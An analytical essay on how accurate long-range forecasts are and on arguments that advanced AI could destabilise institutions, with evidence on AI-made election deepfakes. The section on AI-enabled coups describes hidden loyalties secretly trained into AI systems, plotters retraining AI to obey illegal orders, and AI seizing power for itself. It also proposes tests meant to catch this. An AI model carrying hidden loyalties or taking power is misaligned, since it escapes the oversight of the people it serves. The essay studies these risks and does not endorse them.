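| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column shows the score for giving every case a probability equal to the frequency later observed. This benchmark is hard to beat because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance.

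Across all periods, specialists scored 0.034 on nuclear weapons and the others 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each extra year added about 2.5 times as much error on borders as on nuclear status.

Some of that growth in error was unavoidable, because more borders change in 25 years than in five, and error rises as outcomes become less certain. Comparing forecasters with the base rate allows for this. On borders, their error was about a third smaller than that of the base-rate forecast at five years, but only about an eighth smaller at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was still half that of the base-rate forecast at 25 years.

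The average probabilities show the same contrast between nuclear and border specialists. In forecasts 25 years ahead, nuclear specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that did not. Border specialists gave 37% to the changes that happened and 14% to those that did not. Across all periods, forecasters gave more than even odds to only about a third of the border changes that later occurred. When they gave a change more than even odds, it happened about three times in four.

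*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, measured how often forecasters assigned a higher probability of change to a case that changed than to one that did not. Guessing would score 50%. Nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25. On borders, the score fell from 86% to 75%, so even at 25 years the forecasters had some ability to tell which borders were at risk.

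### Too many bombs and too few new borders

Forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border change. Over 25 years, they gave nuclear spread an average probability of about 18%, when the true rate was 12%, and border change about 20%, when the true rate was 23%. Specialists on nuclear weapons overestimated the risk by less than the other forecasters did, although Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied.

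Most forecasters also raised their estimates too little as the period got longer. A constant risk of 20% every five years compounds to about 67% over 25. Most people whose five-year estimates were 10% or more gave a 25-year figure below what a constant risk implies. That is not always a mistake, because a danger can fade, but a forecaster who judges the next five years well could still underestimate the risk over a generation.

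Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years. On questions about borders, the average forecast of non-specialists was slightly more accurate than that of specialists.

The follow-up suggests that the better nuclear forecasters were foxes, who draw on many ideas, though the study did not measure anyone's style of thinking. On this view, the non-specialists relied on a single theory, that states in a lawless world will build a bomb if they face dangerous neighbours and have the means. Non-specialists did give higher odds than specialists to Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, none of which built one, but they gave lower odds to India, Pakistan and North Korea, which also had dangerous neighbours. People who know less and keep their answers closer to the middle would produce the same pattern without any theory.

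### How much can 47 sets of answers prove?

The nuclear specialists' success depends heavily on three countries. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country, starting year and period as separate evidence, although six of them are for Pakistan. The border changes were not independent either, since Ethiopia was involved in three of the nine, and Russia and Serbia in two each.

Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%, and had to round down to 0% if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding barely affects Brier scores, but it hides the difference between a risk of one in 25 and one in a million, which matters a great deal for rare disasters. The many zeros also suggest that much of the test was easy, but the nuclear specialists kept their lead when the researchers looked only at the harder cases.

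The forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute, so more careful work might have produced better scores. On the other hand, the period contained no great upheaval of the kind that would have lowered their scores. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% for the others. Their lower estimate scored better only because no war happened.

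Tetlock and colleagues also extended their curves into the future and projected that border forecasts would become no better than a 50–50 guess shortly after 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still beat such a guess after a century. Three points in time are a weak basis for this projection, and always answering 50% is a poor strategy for forecasting rare events.

### Why border change is more like collapse

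In a commentary on the study, Daniel Treisman attributed the difference between the two subjects to "causal regularity". A country can't test a bomb without nuclear material, engineers and a government willing to defy foreign pressure. These take years to assemble, and specialists know how to look for them. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed nine years after the forecast.

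Border changes have no such list of requirements. They come about through invasion, civil war, negotiation or a weak central government, and knowing Sudan's borders well helps little in forecasting Ukraine's. Institutions also fail in many ways. Elected leaders, generals and crowds have all brought down governments, and the Soviet breakup was itself a change of borders. The frequencies are similar too, at about 1% a year for border changes (nine among 40 cases in 25 years) and about 2% for the episodes of instability that the Task Force studied.

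Border changes are an imperfect comparison, since a government can lose a province and survive. Banking crises may be more like nuclear proliferation, because debt builds up slowly and can be measured. But for the collapse of a state or regime, the border results suggest that well-informed people can rank the risks 25 years ahead better than chance, and that specialists may do no better than other well-informed people.

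Treisman also found that the effect of economic development on democratisation is easier to predict over long periods than short ones, which favours structural theories. This fits the distinction between pressure and trigger, but long-term prediction is easier only where the pressure has a regular effect, and the theorist has to show that separately.

### Old technology forecasts

Forecasts of technology offer many more cases over similar periods, but they are hard to learn from. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 of them and test whether method, subject or time frame affected accuracy. Luke Muehlhauser, who commissioned the work for Open Philanthropy, concluded that little could be learned from the results, partly because few old forecasts could be compared with a simple baseline. If 60% of a list of predictions came true, for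 example, the forecaster may have been skilled or may have made easy predictions.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. According to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Richard Albright later had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and on time, so Kahn and Wiener had been much too confident about the list as a whole. The share was about 80% for forecasts on computing and communications. This fits Treisman's point about regularity, because computing had followed steady trends for years.

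In 2022, the programmer Dan Luu checked the predictions of well-known futurists and reached a harsher conclusion. Most of the futurists had poor records, and people with detailed knowledge of a subject did better than those who relied on one sweeping idea. Luu graded the predictions himself, but his result resembles Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs.

### Newer tournaments and AI forecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence agency ran a forecasting tournament in which Tetlock's team identified "superforecasters", people who were consistently more accurate than others. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that the questions generally looked less than a year ahead. Muehlhauser thought the results were compatible with accuracy declining "fairly slowly" over longer periods, but such short-range forecasts are weak evidence of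 accuracy 25 years ahead, especially given how steeply accuracy declined in the border forecasts.

A 2022 tournament tested whether people with good short-term forecasting records can be trusted about the long term. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than members of the public. But individuals did not beat rules that predicted no change or a continued trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still did not beat the rule that predicted a continued trend.

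Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Accuracy on the first 38 questions was not associated with any particular view of the risks to humanity by 2100, so choosing the best short-term forecasters would not have settled the long-term disagreement. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

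AI systems have since become strong forecasters. In July 2026, several matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's public benchmark, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. An earlier update had projected this for late 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores dated from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no forecaster, human or machine, had reliably beaten the market prices supplied with some of the questions. More importantly for predictions of collapse, a benchmark that scores systems within weeks can't show how accurately they forecast 25 years ahead.

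Researchers can avoid the wait by asking an AI model about events that happened after its training data end, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. For a recent model, however, those events span only a short period. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 questions and found that telling a model to ignore what it knows about earlier events did not reproduce real forecasting.

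A more promising approach is to train models only on old text. *Introducing talkie* describes a model trained on text from before 1931 and measures how surprising short descriptions of later events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise around the cutoff in several historical models. These results don't yet show whether such models can forecast, because a description can be surprising merely for its unfamiliar words. But a model trained only on text from before 1988 could answer Tetlock's original questions, and researchers could score its answers the same day, provided no later text had slipped into its training data.

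## Why would advanced AI destabilise institutions?

Predictions about AI and institutions often cover decades, and Tetlock's experts were only slightly better than the base rate at forecasting border changes over 25 years. These predictions also concern a situation that has never existed, in which machines can do most of the work people are now paid for. The main arguments start from the fact that governments, armies, courts and universities have always needed many people to run them. They differ on what would happen if that need disappeared, and not all of them imply breakdown, since a state could become stronger and more stable while it stopped serving its citizens.

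### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives two reasons why economies and states serve people fairly well. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Economies and states also depend on people's labour, taxes and cooperation, which gives employers and rulers a reason to treat people tolerably. A government funded by taxes on wages gains when its citizens are healthy and educated, and soldiers who come from the population may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. The paper cites Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens in these ways.

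Their next premise is that AI will become cheaper and better than people at almost every task. Firms that keep human workers will lose business to firms that don't, and governments will face similar pressure from rival states. None of this requires an AI system to plot against anyone. People lose bargaining power as they contribute less, and remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens come to depend on a state that needs them less.

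Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and government. In the milder version, people remain well off but no longer decide much. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and humanity might die out.

This claim gives a direction but no date or rate. It is hard to test because Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could lose influence even while the economy grows, crime falls and elections are held regularly. They suggest measuring the share of national income that goes to workers, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. These measures would show whether AI was replacing people, but not whether people were losing influence as a result, which is the step the argument depends on most.

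Retired people are evidence against a strong version of this argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in armies, and many receive more from the state than they pay in tax. Rich democracies still spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because they vote. A defender could reply that today's workers support pensions because they expect to receive them later, and that the state still needs those workers. Nobody knows how a democracy would treat its citizens if nearly all of them were in the position of pensioners. Like Treisman's estimates for the United States, the argument extrapolates beyond any known case.

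The theory would be seriously weakened if labour's share of income fell by half in several democracies and their governments remained just as responsive to voters for the next twenty years. If voters lost influence first in the countries where labour's share had fallen furthest, that would support it.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in ordinary people because doing so is profitable or because those people could threaten their power. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at most economically valuable work, would bring in revenue without relying on people's work. Governments would then neglect their citizens, as some oil-rich states do.

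Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets back $150,000. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $100,000, it gets back only $30,000 and loses $70,000 on each pupil, so a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior office staff first, then dismiss those they already have, and then replace managers and eventually executives. They acknowledge that regulation, unions and cautious managers could slow this. They give no year for the political effects, but write that the threat to white-collar work is a problem for today's policymakers, not those of 2050 or 2100.

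Drago and Laine write that the curse will be taking hold when other countries' revenues begin to look like those of the oil states. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, while corporate taxes supplied 11.5% in the average OECD country (the OECD is a club of mostly rich countries) in 2022. A test of the theory also needs a measure of neglect, such as school spending per pupil, because revenue figures measure only the pressure on a government. Norway, which is Drago and Laine's own example, has people who are among the best served in the world despite its share of revenue from oil.

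A reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* doubted that anyone could stay in control long enough to enjoy the revenue. The scenario seems to assume that AI progress stops after machines can do every job but before they become dangerous, and that a handful of owners stay roughly level with one another. If AI systems kept improving, their owners might lose control of them, in which case the comparison with an oil well would fail.

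### What oil did to democracy

Oil states are the closest thing to a historical test of both arguments. A "rentier state" is funded by rents, which here means income from controlling a scarce resource. Its ruler, like the Gulf monarchs, can use that income to buy obedience instead of taxing people, so citizens have less power to demand a say in government.

Haber and Menaldo challenged the evidence for this "resource curse" in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another, but countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo followed each country through time, with some data going back to 1800. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources, and many of their results suggested a resource blessing. Of 53 countries that relied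 on resources, only eight seemed to fit the curse, while 19 showed the opposite pattern.

In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found an oil curse that began around 1980. Their first objection was that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil states with their own past, without a control group. The oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but other countries had changed much more. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers.

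Their other objection was about who got the money. No country produced much oil before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries until the 1970s. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that this raised the governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The timing is consistent with the theory, which implies that oil should have protected dictators only after that change.

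However, the effect was modest. In one of their models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they assumed the curse began in 1984 instead of 1980, the fall was 4.7 points. They believe such figures understate the effect, because oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but, on average, has no effect on existing democracies.

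Later research has not ended the dispute. Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) combined the results of many studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy, but its size varied considerably between regions and institutional settings. Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* finds no consensus that a general curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. Some sceptics attribute even this pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, which have many of the oil-rich dictatorships. Outside that region, Guyana began producing oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that oil had not transformed the country's politics as the theory suggests, though a few years is a short test.

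The oil record therefore gives some reason to expect AI revenue to help dictators survive, but little reason to expect it to end established democracies. Drago and Laine partly accept this. They cite Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy*, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They add that few governments are as well run as Norway's was when it found oil. That is true of the world as a whole, but their argument also covers rich democracies, where the evidence from oil is weakest.

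### How far AI resembles oil

If a few American and Chinese companies earned most of the profits from AI, other governments would lose wage taxes without gaining much new revenue. They would resemble oil states before they nationalised their oil industries, except that their old tax base would also be shrinking. These governments would be short of money, which is closer to the fiscal distress in Turchin's theory than to the financial independence of a rentier state.

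Competition could also keep AI from producing rents. An oil well stays valuable because nobody can make another one next door, whereas a rival developer can train a better or cheaper model. The benefits might then go mainly to customers. Drago and Laine expect land, energy and computing power to remain scarce, so their owners could collect the rents instead.

Governments that do collect the money don't always neglect their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose explanation Drago and Laine discuss, argue that oil-rich rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of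 revolt.

Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove that threat, because rulers could use it to detect plots early and could defeat uprisings with cheap autonomous drones. If revolt or an election can still remove a government, it has a reason to look after people who earn it nothing, so the loss of tax revenue is dangerous mainly if citizens also lose the power to punish their rulers. If an autocracy lived on AI revenue and had nothing to fear from its people, but still improved their schools and health care, that would be evidence against the theory.

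### Coups with few accomplices

Would-be dictators have usually needed many accomplices, any of whom could refuse, as Peru's army refused Pedro Castillo. The Moscow coup of 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
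- Someone could secretly train loyalty to one person into systems that an army or government later adopts.
- A few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

"AI-Enabled Coups" concludes that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In Treisman's models, the risk of breakdown is lowest in these countries. But wealth might protect them less if a coup no longer needed many accomplices or much fighting.

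If each accomplice has a 3% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 100 accomplices stays secret about 5% of the time, and one with ten does so about 74% of the time. This calculation assumes that accomplices decide independently, which copies of the same AI system don't do. If a thousand copies control an army's drones, they will probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. A system that reliably refuses could therefore protect a democracy better than a thousand soldiers who each decide for themselves, as long as the plotters can't retrain or replace it. The argument thus depends more on how many people control AI and who can inspect it than on how capable it becomes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for hidden loyalties and wider access to the most capable systems.

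A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would also have to trust the AI to take control of a country and then hand that control to them, with few people able to restrain it. The commenter saw this as an additional danger, because an attempted human coup could make it easy for AI to take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but an overconfident one could go ahead anyway.

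The claim implies that coups will be more likely where AI has replaced soldiers and officials and few people control it. Counting coups would be a slow way to test this. If AI raised the risk to 1% a year in each of ten rich democracies, there would still be a 37% chance of no coup in any of them over ten years. Realistic exercises could provide evidence sooner. Inspectors could order a military AI system to help seize power illegally, and try to modify it so that it obeys. If such systems consistently refused and resisted tampering, the argument would be much weaker.

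### Can courts and universities survive on borrowed expertise?

The arguments about labour and coups require AI to be very capable. *How AI Destroys Institutions*, by the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025), argues that existing systems are enough to destroy the rule of law, universities, the free press and democracy. It defines institutions as the shared norms and values of a field such as medicine or education, rather than the particular hospitals and schools that put them into practice. An institution in this sense lasts only while people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence.

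Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages institutions in three ways. First, people hand over skilled work to systems that seem more reliable than they are, and their own skills decline. If a hospital's trainees never learn to read scans, for example, the hospital will eventually have nobody who can catch the software's mistakes. Second, automation removes the moments at which officials stop, disagree and reconsider. If a welfare office automates its refusals, no clerk will notice that a rule is producing absurd results and argue for changing it. Third, people who consult a machine instead of their colleagues lose the personal ties that give them a common purpose. Hartzog and Silbey expect institutions to become rigid and lose public trust as they use more AI.

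In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey call current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions" and write that using it within an institution immediately gives that institution a half-life. They don't give the half-life in years, so they predict decline without saying how fast it will happen. They limit the claim to AI as it is now designed, but they leave little room for better habits to help, because they don't think the harm necessarily comes from misuse (Hendrix, 2026, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*).

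In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, the cognitive scientist Marcus praised Hartzog and Silbey's paper but wanted "Generative" before "AI" in its title, since the criticism applies to current methods and not to every possible kind of AI. Adding "Generative" would narrow the claim more than Hartzog and Silbey intend, because they also include facial recognition and automated moderation of online content.

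Another law professor, Andrew Perlman, published a reply in January 2026, and Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints the abstract. Perlman questions what Hartzog and Silbey are comparing AI with, which seems to be courts, universities and newspapers as they ought to work. Real ones often fall short. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer, for example, may have to choose between a chatbot's advice and none. Perlman thinks AI might repair some of these failings. His objection shows that their argument lacks a baseline, though not that AI will make the repairs.

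Researchers could test Hartzog and Silbey's argument by comparing universities or government offices that adopted AI early with similar ones that adopted it later. If the early adopters made no more errors, and their staff could still do the work without the software, the case that AI erodes expertise would be weak. A decline in public trust would not be enough to support the argument, because polls have shown trust in civil institutions falling year after year, according to Jotwell, a site where law professors review one another's work. Trust would have to fall faster than before, and fall most where institutions used AI most.

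The definition of destruction also matters. Munger, in *Saving Academics from Themselves*, predicts that the university will survive AI but warns academics that they may not like what it becomes. If universities still taught and awarded degrees in 2040 but had given up most original research, Munger could claim to have been right, and so could Hartzog and Silbey. Davidson's forecast about the Gulf monarchies "in their present form" had the same weakness. Both sides would have to say now which features a university must keep to count as having survived.

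### Would people have time to respond?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that AI will soon take over most work. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They expect organisations to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and many jobs to shift towards supervising it. Their claim is about how quickly people put AI to use, so rapid progress in what AI can do would not refute it.

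Drago and Laine would answer that competition will force companies to adopt AI quickly, because those that hesitate will lose to their rivals. The disagreement is partly about speed, so it should be possible to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong if large companies and government departments handed over most of their office work to AI within a few years of suitable systems becoming available.

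The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe needs no sudden jump in AI's abilities, so it could still happen if adoption is slow. Slow adoption would help only if people used the time to protect their influence, much as European leaders built new defences for the euro once the crisis had begun. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that institutions are safe either. They count job losses, concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the risks of AI, and consider such risks more important than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

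Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a more fundamental criticism. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse. He argues that in both, each change reinforces the next and nothing counteracts the process. Societies have usually fought over new technologies, and strikes, new laws or a change in public attitudes could slow AI down or change the course of events.

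The criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They discuss strikes, boycotts, regulation and revolution, and they believe that people can still intervene. But they claim that these defences weaken as people become less necessary. They also cite the claim, from research on competition between states, that "under competitive conditions, what is effective becomes mandatory". On that view, one country's resistance achieves little if its rivals automate their armies and economies. But a country's voters could still decide how to distribute the gains from automation, and several governments could agree on common limits, as they have for some weapons. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues need to explain when resistance fails.

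He does not think resistance would make the future calm. His "social singularity" is an upheaval that people cause because they expect advanced AI, whether or not it arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing cause it to fail. Fear of mass unemployment could, for example, bring down a government before many people had lost their jobs. A forecast that AI would destabilise that government would then be correct, but the fall would not show that institutions neglect people they no longer need. Historians would have to check whether jobs and tax revenue had changed before the government fell.

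Other writers expect AI to make states stronger. Kulveit and colleagues agree that it could bring more efficient administration, less petty corruption and better surveillance, but they regard the surveillance as part of the danger. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that freedom depends on a balance between the power of the state and the power of society. AI could upset that balance by giving the state the means to watch and control everyone, or by giving private groups so much power that the state loses its authority. A theory that allows for both outcomes can fit almost any history unless a forecaster says in advance which outcome to expect in each country, perhaps based on whether the government or private companies control the most capable systems.

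## Which predictions about AI and institutions can already be checked?

Few long-range arguments about AI come with a date, but some narrower warnings do. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years and warned that AI was amplifying false content that "could destabilize societies". More than 60 countries were due to vote that year. Anyone could cheaply forge a politician's voice or face, and a convincing forgery released just before a vote might mislead voters before it could be corrected.

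The warning specified a period but not how to measure destabilisation. People had raised similar alarms before. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 language model in 2019 partly because it feared that people would use it to spread misinformation, and many people expected AI fakes to disrupt the 2020 American election.

### The fakes of 2024

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case that *WIRED* magazine had collected from the 2024 elections. In 39 of the 78, nobody had meant to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a copy of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making any of the other 39, which were deceptive, without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. Both had publicly predicted that AI would not cause a wave of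 misinformation, so, like Turchin, they were assessing their own forecast.

IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), from an international panel of researchers, gives a darker picture. It lists 215 incidents of generative AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections, with at least one incident in 80% of those countries. The panel judged AI's role harmful in 69% of the incidents. But it built the list from media reports, and journalists are more likely to write about a malicious fake than a translated speech. Such lists also miss whatever circulated only in private messages.

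Other counts compare AI fakes with ordinary falsehoods. Gizmodo reports that the News Literacy Project collected more than 1,000 false claims about the American presidential election and found that only 6% involved AI. Simpler tricks, such as slowing down a recording of Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words, were seven times as common. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute found just 27 viral AI-made items in the European elections, and that these spread mostly among people who already agreed with them.

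The year's most famous fake was a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. PolitiFact reports that a street magician made it in 20 minutes for $1, and that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election, which a little-known nationalist had won. The court mentioned the hidden use of AI, but the intelligence files the government released described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers, not forged recordings. The case supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that spreading a message is harder than making one. It also shows that an online campaign can lead a court to annul an election even if the campaign uses no convincing fakes.

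None of these counts measures how many votes changed, which would require comparing people who saw a fake with similar people who did not. The effect is probably small, because even honest persuasion rarely works in general elections. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on voters' choices was about zero.

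### Better fakes in 2025 and 2026

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) measured views as well as posts. The researchers ran a detector on images from 187,778 posts on three platforms in the six days around the vote and classified 5.9% as AI-made. The detector missed about a fifth of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of genuine images, which implies a true share of about 6.6%. On X, politically harmful fakes received only 0.1% of all views. Realistic imitations of news photographs were rare but attracted more views than most other political fakes, so a single image could still do damage even though harmful fakes received few views overall.

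Ireland came closer to the feared scenario. Days before its presidential election in October 2025, a forged news bulletin showed the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. *CivicBench* (2026), a study of how to detect AI-made political video, cites news reports about fakes in that election and about a fake aimed at Moldova's president.

Campaigns became major users of AI in the American midterms of November 2026. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had identified 164 ads made with AI, 80% of them from Republican candidates or their supporters. More than two-thirds did not disclose their use of AI. By October the project had found 220 such ads, worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters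 ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). These are minimum figures, because researchers can't always tell when an ad used AI.

The Republicans then lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, points to James Talarico, a Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas despite being among the most deepfaked candidates. PolitiFact describes lifelike ads in which Talarico appeared to speak about reckoning with "my whiteness, my masculinity" as a woman hurried children past. His victory does not show whether the ads reduced his margin.

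Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined websites, emails and X posts by 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. Their software flagged 7.6% of texts and 6.1% of images as AI-made, and use rose in most types of race between 2024 and 2025. The figure for images is unreliable. In a trial on 340 images, half of them AI-made, the software wrongly flagged about one genuine image in ten (5.2% of all results). At that rate, it would have flagged more than 6.1% of the campaign images even if none had been AI-made. The finding on disclosure is clearer, as no candidate had disclosed using AI in a sample of 505 posts with flagged images.

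Most of the warnings were about forgeries, but AI may persuade people more through conversation. In experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, talking to a chatbot that favoured one presidential candidate moved opposing voters about four points on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a video ad. Few people have sought out such conversations during real campaigns. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had asked a chatbot about the midterms. It also reports an audit in which 92 to 95% of answers about voting rules were accurate, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. Counting only people who question chatbots understates exposure to AI, because about two in five voters in a survey that Xinhua cites had received election information through an AI search summary.

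IFES's *Brave New Ballot* and the Munich Security Conference both argue that the mild results of 2024 are no reason to relax, because AI content is becoming more common and AI tools more persuasive. That is reasonable, but people could have said the same after the quiet election of 2020. Anyone who still expects serious disruption should now say what would count as serious disruption in 2028, such as a court annulling a result because of a forged recording.

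### The liar's dividend

In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that fakes could also do damage without deceiving anyone. Once people knew that recordings could be forged, a guilty politician could dismiss a genuine one, an advantage they called the "liar's dividend". In September 2025 President Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was AI-made, although his own team had indicated that it was real. By 2026 experts feared that voters would start to doubt genuine footage as well as fall for fakes (Walker 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

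Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the prediction on more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people real scandals involving politicians, sometimes followed by a denial that called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had watched it on video, so the results support the prediction only for text. However, they ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before most people had seen a convincing AI video, and denials of genuine footage may work better today.

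### When writing stops being costly

In October 2026 OpenAI reported stopping an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes a researcher who said the copy read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Editors had relied partly on how much work it took to invent a plausible reporter.

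Many institutions rely on effort in this way, including public consultations. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's health programme for poor people. They made up more than half of all the comments on the federal website, and people who tried to pick them out did no better than chance. Weiss warned that automated comments could swamp such consultations. Fraudsters had already done this without advanced AI. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments submitted on American internet rules in 2017 were fake.

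Scientific peer review provides better measurements of the same mechanism. In *Science* in 2025, Keigo Kusumegi, Yian Yin and colleagues estimated that scientists' output rose by 24 to 89% after they seemed to start using language models, depending on the field and the author's background. Polished, complex prose had once been a sign of a better paper, but among papers written with AI help it was associated with lower quality. Editors therefore had more to read and had lost a useful way to judge it.

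Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rose from about 7,300 for 2024 to more than 19,000 for 2026. Part of that growth reflects the subject's popularity. Reviewers also used AI. Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference as entirely AI-written, but only about 1% of the papers. GPTZero, a rival, checked more than 4,800 papers accepted by NeurIPS, another leading conference, and found invented references in about 50 of them.

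Institutions responded by making it harder again to submit work. From September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health accepted no more than six grant applications a year from each scientist, after some had submitted dozens. The main preprint server for computer science stopped taking survey articles that had not already passed review. IJCAI, a third AI conference, introduced a $100 fee for papers whose authors were also submitting others. These measures protect reviewers' time, but they also shut out some honest work.

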